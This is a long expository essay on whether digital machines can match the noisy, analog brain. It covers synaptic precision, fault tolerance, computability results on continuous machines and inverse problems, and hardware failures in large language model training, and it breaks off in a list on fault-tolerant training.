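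The timing of spikes is noisy too, so a neuron that receives exactly the same input twice fires at slightly different times. In *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision*, Kuriscak, Marsalek and colleagues (2012) found that random release of transmitter was the largest cause in a detailed computer model of a hippocampal neuron. According to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, random channel behaviour in long axons could add up to several milliseconds of variation.

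Noise may also build up from one stage to the next, as it does in von Neumann's analog chains. *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* cites simultaneous recordings from three successive stages of the visual system, in which cells responded much more variably in the cortex than in the retina. The simulations in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* indicate that the cortex could still use the timing of individual spikes as a code despite such noise, though they don't show that it generally does.

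Firing rate and timing precision limit how much information one neuron can convey quickly. Neurons rarely sustain 100 spikes a second, so in a tenth of a second a neuron can fire between zero and ten times. That gives eleven possible counts, or at most 3.5 bits, ignoring noise. If spike timing carries information and is precise to five milliseconds, a single spike can mark one of about 20 moments in the same period, or about 4.3 bits. Several well-timed spikes could carry more.

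### Is the noise useful?

Noise sometimes helps a neuron respond to weak input. Rusakov and colleagues simulated a neuron with 50 synapses whose combined input usually fell just short of the threshold for firing, so the neuron hardly ever fired. When they made the strength of each synapse's response vary by about 5 per cent, the input sometimes crossed the threshold and the neuron fired fairly reliably.

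Making the cell more excitable worked even better, however. When the input is already above the threshold, noise only removes information, and a neuron with a perfectly adjusted threshold would do best with no noise. Rusakov and colleagues suggest that real neurons can't keep their thresholds there, because learning constantly changes the strength of their inputs. Noise then lets some weak signals through and widens the range of inputs to which a neuron responds. Missed releases also save transmitter, which takes energy to release. So noise may be a sensible compromise for a brain, but this is not evidence that a machine with adjustable thresholds and less noise would be less intelligent.

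### How many strengths can a synapse have?

Synapses are the brain's nearest counterpart to the weights of an artificial neural network, because learning changes their strength. Even if that strength varies continuously, imprecise learning limits how much detail a synapse can hold. Neuroscientists can estimate this limit when one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. The two have had the same history of signals, so learning should make them equally strong, and any difference between them indicates how imprecise learning is.

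Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, looked for such pairs in electron-microscope images of the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming new memories. They estimated each synapse's strength from the volume of its spine head, the small bulb on the dendrite where the synapse sits. The largest heads had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. But in the 17 pairs they compared, from three rats, the two volumes were nearly the same, with a typical variation of only 8.3 per cent.

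They then calculated how many distinguishable sizes fit into the whole range. An observer who has to tell two neighbouring sizes apart, and should be right 69 per cent of the time, needs each size to be about 17 per cent larger than the one below. The number of sizes is therefore

log 60 / log 1.17 ≈ 26

which corresponds to 4.7 bits. If the observer must be right 76 per cent of the time, there are about 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

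Later estimates are similar or lower. In *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the main set of rat data by sorting the spine heads into non-overlapping bins. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. These sizes could store 4.59 bits if all were equally common, but store 4.1 bits at the frequencies observed. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* reports only 1.9 to 3.4 bits, or about four to ten states, across several populations of mammalian spines.

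The part of a synapse's strength that learning controls may be smaller still. *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* (Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues, 2022) reports 160 cases in the visual cortex of a mouse where one neuron contacted another through exactly two synapses, often far apart. The synapses' sizes were best described as the sum of a two-state part, small or large, and a graded part. Both synapses were in the small state in 49 per cent of the pairs and both in the large state in 33 per cent, so they differed in only 18 per cent. The graded parts showed little or no correlation within a pair.

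Dorkenwald and colleagues suspect that much of the graded variation is spontaneous fluctuation. If so, learning stores closer to one bit than five at each of these synapses. They are cautious because the two-state pattern disappeared when they included synapses from axons whose cell bodies lay outside the mapped tissue, so it may hold only for connections between certain types of cell. The pattern also doesn't refute the hippocampal estimate, which comes from a different region and from synapses much closer together.

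The size of a synapse seems to hold between one and five bits. The whole synapse may store more, since Bartol and colleagues found that the paired spines also had closely matched necks, whose width may affect signalling independently of the synapse's size. But these measurements don't support the idea that a synapse stores unlimited detail.

Synapses with a limited number of states can still store memories well. Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated how much information a neuron can store with such synapses. The capacity is similar to that of synapses with continuous, unbounded strengths, up to a critical number of synapses per neuron that is comparable to the number in real brains.

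### The price of precision

Even a precisely set strength is hard to read, because each spike may or may not release transmitter. If the probability of release is p, the number of releases after n spikes has a relative error of

√((1 − p) / (np))

Bartol and colleagues used this formula to estimate how long a synapse must average its input to set its size with an error of 8.3 per cent. With a release probability of 0.2, the synapse needs 581 spikes, which takes nearly ten minutes at one spike a second and 23 seconds at 25 a second. Chemical processes inside the spine work over minutes or hours, so a synapse could adjust its size this slowly.

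A person who has to catch a ball cannot wait that long. But the formula also applies to n synapses that carry the same signal at the same time, if they fail independently. With 581 such synapses, a receiving cell gets the signal to within 8.3 per cent from a single volley of spikes.

Reducing the error to 0.1 per cent, or about ten bits of precision, would take 4 million synapses. Each further bit halves the error but requires four times as many synapses, while a digital machine needs only one more binary digit. The brain's fast computations must therefore use low precision for most of their signals.

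### How brains cope with small faults

Averaging also protects the brain against the death of individual cells. Suppose that 10,000 neurons each indicate, with some noise, which direction an arm should move, and that the brain acts on their average. If 1,000 of them die at random, the error of the average grows by only about 5 per cent, a clear case of graceful degradation. Neuroscientists call it population coding when many cells jointly represent a quantity in this way.

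A neuron that adds up its inputs instead of averaging them would receive 10 per cent less input after such a loss. Neurons can compensate by homeostatic adjustment. A neuron whose activity stays unusually low for hours or days tends to strengthen its excitatory synapses together, which largely preserves the differences in strength that store what it has learned.

Other compensation may be part of the cell's normal layout. Signals that start farther out on a dendrite weaken more on their way to the cell body. In *Release probability increases towards distal dendrites boosting high-frequency signal transfer*, Jensen, Kopach and colleagues (2021) found that synapses farther from the cell body release transmitter more reliably in hippocampal slices from rats and mice.

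Alcohol and caffeine pose a different problem, because they affect many neurons at once. Three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee are enough to change the thresholds of neurons, and von Neumann used to ask how a person can drink that much and still think, speak and walk. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch answered in *The Stability of Biological Systems* with circuits whose output stays the same even when every threshold shifts in the same direction.

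Three cells are enough for such a circuit. Two of them receive the signals A and B, and each fires only when both signals arrive. Both cells inhibit a third cell, but only the second inhibits it strongly enough to silence it alone. The third cell therefore fires unless A and B both arrive. Now suppose that a drug lowers all three thresholds:

- The first cell fires whenever B arrives.
- The second cell fires whenever A arrives.
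- The third cell has become harder to silence, and stops firing only when both of the others inhibit it.

Every cell now follows a different rule, but the third cell still fires unless A and B both arrive. McCulloch estimated that about one in 16 randomly chosen triplets of cells has this kind of stability. He showed that nets of highly simplified neurons can be stable in this way, but not that brains rely on it. The principle does not require analog hardware, since his cells either fire or stay silent.

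The brain's materials also help it withstand faults. Von Neumann pointed out that two pieces of metal at different voltages may weld together if they touch, causing a permanent short circuit, while a nerve cell's injured membrane usually repairs itself after a short delay. Cells also constantly replace their proteins, and *Formation and Maintenance of Robust Long-Term Information Storage* uses a model to show how a memory might outlast the parts that hold it. In the model, information persisted when connections tended to settle around two levels, but not when they clustered around one. This resembles signal restoration in a digital memory. The brain may therefore need something like discrete states to preserve information for years, even if it computes with continuous ones.

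### Which damage does the brain survive?

The brain copes best when faults are scattered and gradual. Between the ages of 20 and 90, people lose roughly a tenth of the neurons in their cerebral cortex. This is tens of thousands of cells a day, but no single day's loss has a noticeable effect. In Parkinson's disease, dopamine-producing cells deep in the brain die over many years. The remaining cells and their targets compensate at first, so tremor and stiffness usually appear only after a large share of the cells, often around half, has died. The symptoms then grow steadily worse.

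A young brain can even survive the loss of half its cerebrum. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one cerebral hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Most of these children can walk afterwards, and many can talk, even if they lost the use of the left hemisphere, which handles most language in most people. They usually lose half their field of vision and fine control of one hand, and many have learning difficulties.

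These operations do not show that half of a healthy brain is spare. The removed hemisphere has usually been diseased for years, often since before birth, so the other may already have taken over some of its work. Age also affects recovery. After a stroke in the language areas, adults can relearn some of what they lost as surviving regions take over, but many never speak normally again.

Much smaller injuries can do more harm if they destroy a part of the brain that no other part can replace. In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing the inner parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus on each side. Molaison could still hold a conversation and did well on intelligence tests, but he could form almost no new memories of events for the remaining 55 years of his life. A small stroke in the brainstem can leave a person fully conscious but unable to move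 anything except the eyes, because nearly all commands to the muscles pass through it.

Redundancy fails in brains, as in machines, when many parts go wrong together. If the heart stops, a person loses consciousness within about 15 seconds, and lasting brain damage can begin within about five minutes, because all neurons depend on the same supply of oxygen. In an epileptic seizure, large groups of neurons fire at the same time, so a thousand cells convey little more information than one, even though each cell may be intact.

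Some faults are in every cell from the start. Huntington's disease results from too many repeats of a three-letter sequence in a single gene, and it gradually destroys memory, judgement and control of movement, usually from middle age. Lanier was right that most small genetic changes do little or no harm, but this one is fatal. Like a design fault, it is present in every neuron, so spare neurons offer no protection.

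## Can a discrete machine do everything a continuous one can?

A digital machine rounds the numbers it stores, even if its parts never fail. If thinking depends on differences smaller than the rounding, better parts and more redundancy will not help. Turing (1950) listed this among the objections to thinking machines and accepted its premise. He wrote that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine", because a small error about the impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse leaving it.

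### Turing's reply and Kurzweil's

Turing argued that a person who sees only a machine's typed answers would find it very hard to tell whether the machine is digital or continuous. His example was a differential analyser, an analog machine for solving equations, asked for the value of π. A digital computer cannot predict exactly which slightly wrong number the analyser will type, but it can imitate the analyser by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 5, 15, 55, 19 and 6 per cent.

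A digital machine can imitate the analyser because the analyser's errors follow a simple pattern, which fits in a table of five numbers. Nobody has such a table for what a person might say in a conversation. Turing's example therefore makes it plausible that continuity does not by itself make a machine's answers detectably different. But a digital machine would still need a person's abilities before it could imitate a person's imprecision.

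The computer pioneer Maurice Wilkes revived the objection in 1992, arguing that digital computers cannot simulate the analog brain. His conclusion would follow if the brain used unlimited analog accuracy, but no physical device has that. Body temperature, blood sugar and tiredness all change how neurons respond, yet people remain intelligent. Even the common 32-bit floating-point format holds about seven decimal digits, while few parts of the brain are stable to two digits.

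Kurzweil replied that digital machines can simulate analog processes to any desired accuracy. He added in *Responses to contrarianism in AI* that engineers could also build analog parts into their machines if necessary.

A neuron's membrane provides a simple test of the claim about accuracy. When input stops, the voltage decays towards its resting value, typically with a time constant of about 20 milliseconds. In that time, the gap between the two shrinks to 36.8 per cent of its starting size. A digital program can divide the 20 milliseconds into 200 steps and reduce the gap by 0.5 per cent at each step. This gives 36.7 per cent, a relative error of about 0.25 per cent. Steps a tenth as long reduce the error to 0.025 per cent. Even the larger error is far smaller than the variation in synapse size, which was about 8 per cent in the rat measurements.

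### Can an analog machine imitate a digital one?

Kurzweil also claimed that the converse is not true, so that analog machines cannot simulate digital ones. Taken literally, this is wrong. Every digital chip is a set of analog transistors that imitates a digital machine, and a differential equation can do the same on paper. Consider

dx/dt = x − x³

If x starts at 0.9, the right-hand side is positive and x rises towards 1. If it starts at 1.1, the right-hand side is negative and x falls towards 1. Negative starting values settle at −1 in the same way. The equation is continuous, but it restores a signal to one of two states, as a logic gate does.

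Ulmann and colleagues report that a differential equation that uses only addition and multiplication, with ordinary fractions as constants, can simulate any Turing machine. *The complexity of computing in continuous time* (2024) gives a construction that corrects errors as it runs, so it still works when small disturbances affect the equation.

Kurzweil's claim is partly true, because high precision is hard to achieve in analog hardware. To hold 1,000 bits of memory in a single voltage, a machine would have to distinguish 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels, which no circuit can do. It could easily use 1,000 voltages with two levels each, but that would be a digital memory. In practice, an analog machine imitates a digital one by restoring its signals to separate states.

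### Networks with infinitely precise weights

Analog machines might still have abilities that digital ones lack. Turing proved in 1936 that there are problems no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will stop or run forever. If continuous machines could solve such problems, Kurzweil's claim of "any desired accuracy" would have an important exception.

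In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that an idealized neural network could determine whether any given program eventually halts, which no Turing machine can do. Their networks feed their outputs back into their inputs, and each weight can be any real number, including those with infinitely many digits. In a simplified version of the idea, every program is numbered, and one weight stores the answers in its binary digits. The first digit is 1 if program 1 halts and 0 if it does not, the second does the same for program 2, and so on. To look up program 1,000, the network repeatedly doubles the number and removes the leading digit until it reaches the thousandth. If the weights are ordinary fractions, the same networks can do only what Turing machines can.

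The network reads whether a program halts from answers stored in its weight from the start, instead of computing it, and no one knows how to put those answers there. Reading the thousandth binary digit also requires a weight accurate to one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, whereas the size of a synapse seems to store between one and five bits.

Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen then found that even a small fixed amount of noise reduces such a network with a given number of units to a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states. Values closer together than the noise are indistinguishable, so only a limited number of the network's states can be reliably told apart. The network is therefore weaker than a Turing machine, which has unlimited memory. But a real digital computer is also a finite automaton. A laptop with eight gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 64 billion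 states.

Ulmann and colleagues report that continuous machines have exactly the power of Turing machines if designers can make the noise as small as they like, but never zero. They call the apparent extra power of continuous machines an artefact of assuming unbounded precision and noise-free constants, which no physical machine has.

The opposite mistake is to think that analog machines are weaker because they are imprecise. In 1941, Claude Shannon described an idealized version of the differential analyser, the machine in Turing's example. It consists of units that add, multiply and integrate. Two integrators connected in a loop, for instance, solve

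dy₁/dt = y₂ and dy₂/dt = −y₁

and so produce a sine and a cosine. Shannon required the machine to output the value of a function at time t exactly when the clock reaches t. Under that rule it cannot produce some well-known functions, such as the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. If the machine may instead take its time and approach the answer more and more closely, as digital programs do, the gamma function is within its reach. Under this more generous rule, Shannon's machine and the Turing machine can compute exactly the same real functions on any bounded range.

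Kurzweil also considered the argument that people can solve problems that Turing machines cannot. He replied that people can only make educated guesses at such problems, and that machines can guess too. No one has shown that a person can solve the halting problem in general, so there is no known ability of this kind that the brain's continuity could explain.

### Can an analog machine compute faster?

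Even if analog and digital machines can solve the same problems, analog ones might solve them with much less work. Running time is a poor measure of an analog machine's work, because multiplying the right-hand side of a differential equation by 1,000 makes the solution pass through the same values 1,000 times faster. Olivier Bournez, Daniel Graça and Amaury Pouly therefore measured the length of the curve that the solution traces, which does not depend on how fast the solution moves along it.

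They proved that a Turing machine can compute a function in polynomial time if and only if a differential equation of Shannon's type can compute it along a curve of polynomial length. Polynomial time is the usual definition of efficient computation. Ulmann and colleagues add that a Turing machine's memory corresponds to the precision that the continuous quantities need. So if an analog machine of this kind seems to solve a hard problem quickly, either its curve is extremely long or it needs extremely fine precision.

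This equivalence ignores polynomial factors, which can be large. An analog chip could be thousands of times faster or more efficient than a digital one without contradicting the theorem. Quantum computers may be a real exception, since they seem to solve some problems, such as factoring large numbers, in far fewer steps than any Turing machine. Kurzweil found no evidence that neurons compute this way.

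### What no Turing machine can do for inverse problems

The most serious recent case for a digital limit comes from Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok, who work on computing theory and the mathematics of deep learning in Munich. It concerns inverse problems, in which someone has to reconstruct an object from indirect measurements. In a CT scan, for example, each measurement gives the total amount of X-rays that the body absorbed along one line, and a computer has to work out the picture. In symbols,

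y = Ax + e

where x is the unknown picture, written as a list of N numbers, y is the list of m measurements, the matrix A describes how the scanner produces measurements from a picture, and e is noise. Usually there are fewer measurements than unknowns, so infinitely many pictures fit the data.

The computer needs a further rule to choose between them. A common one, called basis pursuit, selects the picture with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that match the measurements to within a tolerance ε:

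minimize |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x_N|, subject to ‖Ax − y‖ ≤ ε

This favours pictures in which most numbers are zero. Engineers also train neural networks to go straight from the measurements to the picture.

*Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) proves that, when the permitted error is small, no Turing machine can take every matrix and list of measurements of a given size and always return an answer within that error of a correct solution to this problem. The same holds for a related rule called the lasso. Neither a faster chip nor a longer calculation can guarantee an error below a certain limit. Consequently, no training program can guarantee a neural network of any requested accuracy for all these problems. Earlier research on which the paper builds had already found, for permitted errors of one in a thousand and smaller, sets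 of inputs on which every algorithm fails.

A picture with two unknown numbers and one measurement is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose that there is no noise and that the measurement gives

a·x₁ + x₂ = 1

If a is 1.01, the best solution uses only x₁, giving a sum of 0.99, while using only x₂ would give 1. If a is 0.99, using only x₁ would give a sum of 1.01, so the best solution uses only x₂. As a falls below 1, the answer jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

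Now suppose the computer can read any finite number of digits of a, and a is exactly 1. However many digits it reads, it cannot rule out that a is very slightly above or below 1. It must eventually stop reading and answer. If it answers (1, 0), it would also give that answer for a value just below 1 with the same digits, where the correct answer is (0, 1). A compromise such as (½, ½) is wrong by about 0.7 in both cases. No program can therefore guarantee an error below 0.7 for every value of a.

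In this example, the computer fails only if it has to choose the exact optimum when two answers are nearly tied. When a is very close to 1, the two answers fit the measurement equally well and have almost the same sum, so either is nearly optimal under the rule. Even if the true picture was (0, 1), neither a machine nor a person would have a good reason, based on the measurement, to prefer it to (1, 0).

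### What changes on a Blum-Shub-Smale machine

The Blum-Shub-Smale machine is an idealized computer that stores real numbers with all their digits. It can add, subtract, multiply and divide them, and compare two of them in a single step. In the example, it correctly determines whether a is greater than 1, even if a differs from 1 only in the trillionth digit.

*Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware* (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, 2022) shows that one such machine can handle every inverse problem of a given size, if the problems are in real numbers. The proof uses a method, dating back to the logician Alfred Tarski, for finding the smallest value of a polynomial within a region defined by other polynomials. The method may be far too slow in practice, but the proof requires only that it eventually finish.

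The result is less clear-cut for complex numbers, which are the natural choice in magnetic resonance imaging. With complex numbers, neither the idealized Blum-Shub-Smale machine nor the Turing machine can solve the original problem. Boche, Fono and Kutyniok have to alter the problem, for instance by accepting an approximate version, to get one that the Blum-Shub-Smale machine can solve but the Turing machine cannot.

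They conclude that analog hardware might allow reliable solutions that digital hardware does not, and they mention neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, as a possible route. But they warn that it is unclear whether anyone can build a Blum-Shub-Smale machine, and that the model is unsuitable for judging today's analog hardware, which does not store infinitely many digits. If a chip represents a number by a current with 1 per cent noise, it cannot distinguish 1.001 from 0.999, as any digital computer can.

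Other researchers gave the Blum-Shub-Smale machine better and better approximations instead of exact inputs, and found that it then fails just as the Turing machine does. Boche and colleagues object that this ignores the machine's main strength, processing real numbers exactly. Their objection is fair as a point about the model, but a scanner's measurements are always inexact, and so are the signals that reach a brain. The barrier comes from not knowing the input exactly, so it also applies to physical analog hardware.

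In the 2022 papers, Boche and colleagues also write that their findings cover inverse problems under particular rules and do not question the power of deep learning. They add that the barrier may have nothing to do with the instability of today's neural networks. A program for one fixed, known problem may still exist, and a hospital scanner normally has a known design.

In *Mathematical Algorithm Design for Deep Learning under Societal and Judicial Constraints*, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2024) point out that analog computing has no universally accepted mathematical model. They add that human intelligence, if it is an algorithm at all, presumably lacks such guarantees too, since people have cognitive biases. AI systems could prevail without them by doing better than people on average, as self-driving cars might by having fewer accidents. *The Shared Prosperity Internet* (2026) suggests that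 analog designs could be more trustworthy than digital ones in certain respects, but it presents this as a postulate and lists noise as an open difficulty.

### Does rounding help?

Real digital systems usually round their inputs and solve the rounded problem instead of working with infinitely precise numbers. Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of this rounding in *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*.

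They first considered problems with real numbers and found two more barriers. A program that sorts real inputs into classes can be correct on every input only if, for each class, some program can confirm each member in finite time. Most ways of dividing up the real numbers fail this condition. They also proved that no training program can recover every real-valued neural network from examples of its behaviour, even though each one is computable. This second barrier weakens if the trained network only has to be approximately right.

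When the inputs and weights come from a discrete set, these barriers disappear or can be partly overcome. In the two-number example, suppose a is known to be one of 0.98, 0.99, 1.00, 1.01 and so on. The computer can then determine whether a is above, below or equal to 1, and it always finds a correct answer.

Boche and colleagues warn that the rounding itself runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a computer must round a real number to the nearest integer and has read 0.4999 so far. The true value might be slightly below 0.5 or exactly 0.5, and reading more 9s will never settle which. No program can always tell which rounded problem faithfully represents the original, so a guarantee for the rounded problem does not necessarily hold in the real world. However, a sensor with limited accuracy causes the same problem on any hardware.

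### The cost of simulating a neuron

A digital machine may be able to simulate a continuous process in principle but need too many steps to do it in practice. In *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026) study how the computing time for linear differential equations grows with n, the number of correct binary digits in the answer. These equations describe many electrical circuits and the simplest models of neurons.

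Nearly all these equations can have a "complexity blowup", meaning that a computer can calculate some smooth input quickly, but the time it needs to calculate the corresponding output grows faster than any power of n. The only exceptions are equations whose output can be a fixed combination of the input and its rates of change. This result assumes that no fast method exists for a large class of counting problems, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

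The difficulty comes from integration, the adding up of an input over time. Suppose a lamp depends on n switches in some complicated way, and someone wants to know how many of the 2ⁿ settings turn it on. Checking one setting is easy, but checking them all is slow. Mathematicians can design an input curve with a tiny bump for each setting that turns the lamp on. A computer can quickly calculate the curve's height at any point, but calculating the exact area under it would solve the counting problem, because one can find the number of working settings from the area.

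Fono, Wedlich and colleagues apply this to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard model in which a voltage builds up from incoming current, leaks away and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. Calculating the voltage very accurately can lead to the blowup. A neuron might seem to add up the area easily.

But a neuron could not read the answer from the voltage, because of noise. 100 switches have about 10³⁰ settings, so the voltage would have to be accurate to about one part in 10³⁰ to show whether one more setting worked. The noise in a real neuron is vastly larger than that. At the precision neurons have, a few hundred simple steps were enough to compute the decaying voltage above.

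Fono and colleagues list reasons why the practical effect may be small. Their proof shows that troublesome inputs exist but doesn't identify them, and it describes the worst case, which may be rare. The blowup may be negligible at low accuracy or begin only at very high accuracy. In the neuron model, it may also occur after the neuron has already fired, when the old voltage no longer matters. Simulating a brain could still take a lot of computation, but that would be because it has so many cells and synapses, not because it is continuous.

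### Chaos

Rounding is a bigger problem in chaotic systems, where small differences grow exponentially. A simple example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3 plus 10⁻¹⁵, the difference between them roughly doubles at each step. After about 50 steps, the runs are unrelated. Each additional decimal digit of precision postpones this by only three or four steps, so a digital computer's calculation soon diverges from the exact path.

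It usually keeps the typical behaviour. Both runs spend about 20 per cent of their steps below 0.1, as nearly every exact path does. Weather models likewise cannot forecast whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but can estimate how often it rains in April.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a rounded path stays close to an exact one, which they call shadowing. In 1987, Stephen Hammel, James Yorke and Celso Grebogi proved this for a computer's path of 10 million steps under the similar rule 3.8x(1 − x). The computer's path diverged from the exact path that began at the same number, but it stayed within 10⁻⁸ of an exact path that began at a slightly different number.

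Shadowing does not always work. It fails for the rule that doubles x and drops any whole number in front of the decimal point. Nearly every exact path under this rule wanders over the whole range from 0 to 1 for ever. In the usual 64-bit format, a run that starts at 0.3 reaches exactly 0 after 54 steps and stays there, because each doubling shifts one binary digit out of the number and nothing replaces it. The digital machine therefore gets even the typical behaviour wrong. Adding a random binary digit to the end of the number at each step fixes this, much as noise constantly disturbs the last digits of any physical quantity.

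A brain would not repeat its activity exactly, even from the same starting state, because noise slightly changes when its neurons fire. If brain activity is chaotic, these differences grow, and a person who could live through the same minute twice might soon have different thoughts the second time. Both trains of thought could be equally intelligent. Similarly, a digital simulation may reason as well as a particular brain even if it fails to predict what that brain would do.

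### Does a machine have to model the brain?

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a more ambitious argument from unpredictability in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They claim that software can reach human-level intelligence only by emulating the human brain and the rest of the system that produces thought. Emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how this system behaves. But the brain is a complex system, and they think no mathematics can model such systems well enough. Even an approximation must fail, they say, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality".

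Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that Landgrebe and Smith prove much less than they claim. Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that a solution exists, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They show at most that known mathematical methods cannot model the brain completely, and then cite eminent physicists for the view that no better methods will come. Rapaport also points out that the experts they cite on complex systems call these systems algorithmic.

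Rapaport's more important objection is that perfect emulation is unnecessary. People differ in intelligence, so there is no single standard brain to copy, and a machine only has to come within the human range. People also have to act on incomplete models of the world, because nobody could take in everything. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable either. Rapaport suggests comparing how many serious accidents self-driving cars and human drivers have instead.

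The exponential deviation is a good reason to doubt long predictions of one person's behaviour, but a weak reason to doubt that a machine can hold a conversation, which does not require predicting anyone's exact words. Landgrebe and Smith also thought it impossible to collect enough data to train a network that responds suitably in any conversation. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, now converse on almost any subject without a model of the brain. If no mathematics can describe the brain, an engineer who sets up an analog computer to follow equations has the same problem, so the argument is not specific to digital hardware.

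In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the brain being physical does not show that a program of rules can think. Planets move around the sun according to differential equations without solving them. Similarly, the brain may obey physical laws that a computer could in principle calculate, without following any rules for thinking that a programmer could write down. Simulating the brain's physics would not require such rules, but Dreyfus thought it would take far too much computation. He cited an estimate by the physicist Hans Bremermann that even a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process no more than about 10⁹³ bits.

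Dreyfus was right that these are different projects, and his criticism was serious for the AI programs of his time, which applied hand-written rules to symbols. Neural networks take a third approach. They learn from examples how outputs should depend on inputs, without using a programmer's rules for thinking or simulating the brain's molecules. The only rules the chip follows are those for multiplying and adding. Whether a network learns enough this way depends on its training and size, and Dreyfus's argument about planets does not settle it.

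### Analog processes on digital machines

George Dyson, a historian of computing, argues in *The Third Law* (2019) that digital machines are already turning into analog ones. In analog computing as he describes it, the complexity is in the pattern of connections, not the code, and the frequency of signals matters, not the exact order of the symbols. He compares this change to how engineers once built digital computers out of vacuum tubes, which are analog parts. Now, he says, large networks of digital computers treat streams of bits collectively, as a vacuum tube treats a stream of electrons.

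One of his examples is a traffic map. Cars report their speed and position and receive the map in exchange. No central model controls the traffic. Drivers change their routes in response to the map, which changes the traffic and therefore the map. Every phone and server in the system is digital, but a single lost report makes hardly any difference, because the map depends on how many cars are moving and how fast.

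Dyson uses "analog" loosely here, since the numbers in the servers are still discrete rather than continuously varying physical quantities. He says there is no precise distinction between analog and digital computing. But his examples show that a system can tolerate small errors and respond gradually even when every component works with 0s and 1s. A neural network on a digital chip does the same when it adds up thousands of products, none of which decides the result alone.

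Dyson, often counted among the critics of digital AI, believes that machines that really think are more likely to be analog. But in his essay for Edge, he allows that they may be analog processes running on digital components. He also denies that a single deterministic machine will ever think as people do, but makes an exception for networks of such machines that behave unpredictably as a whole. On that view, engineers can build a thinking machine without replacing digital chips and, as Dyson points out, without fully understanding how it works.

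## What happens when the hardware running a neural network makes errors?

A neural network can tolerate many small errors because it adds up thousands of products, but a single wrong bit can make one of its numbers enormous. Developers of large language models have been able to measure the effects of these errors in practice because they run so many chips for so long that hardware faults are routine.

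### Crashes during training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips for months. Many of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many multiplications at once. At each training step, each group of GPUs processes different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would reduce the network's error. The groups add up their gradients, and each makes the same changes to its own copy of the weights. Normally no GPU can start the next step until all the others have finished, so the whole run halts if one GPU fails.

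According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78 per cent of them. The individual GPUs were fairly reliable, with one interruption for nearly six years of GPU time, but the run stopped often because it needed all of them at once. Even so, it spent more than 90 per cent of its time training.

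Developers limit the losses with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume a run. According to *SCOUT* (2026), restarting the program is often enough after a software failure, but after a hardware fault someone has to repair, replace or exclude the faulty machine. The GPUs then load the latest checkpoint and repeat the work done since. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a crash wastes 15 minutes of work on average, plus the time needed to find the fault and restart.

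ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reduced both losses. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint after every step and slows training by less than 1 per cent. It keeps backup copies on machines that are unlikely to fail together. It also keeps a few tested spare machines running, four for a job with 1,024 machines. If the system cannot quickly identify the faulty machine, it removes a group of about eight, although six or seven may be healthy. In a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs, up to 97 per cent of the time went into productive training.

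Many interruptions are not caused by faulty parts. Of the incidents ByteDance recorded across all its training jobs in three months, 17 per cent were deliberate restarts, mostly because engineers had changed the code. Component faults and design faults can also produce the same error. In one month, ByteDance's large jobs had 62 failures in which a program tried to use memory it was not allowed to access. The engineers' own code caused 41 of these, and the infrastructure caused 21.

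Google has shortened the delay from each hardware failure by letting training continue without the broken part. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes training on several clusters of 8,960 chips each, where hardware failures interrupted the work several times an hour. The system drops the affected slice of chips and continues at about 97 per cent of full speed until the slice recovers. Each interruption lasts tens of seconds, compared with ten minutes or more when the system had to wait for replacement machines. Over the whole run, the chips spent 93.4 per cent of the time computing.

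Restarting all the GPUs after each failure becomes impractical in still larger runs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that Meta achieved 95 to 97 per cent productive time with about 32,000 GPUs. With 100,000, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to ten minutes, which could leave as little as eight minutes of training out of every 18, or 44 per cent.

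Their solution is to restart only the group of GPUs that contains the fault:

1. A GPU fails. Its group, which may contain thousands of GPUs, stops, and the other groups go on training.
2. The failed group restarts with a replacement and copies the current weights from a healthy group, while the healthy groups process the next examples.
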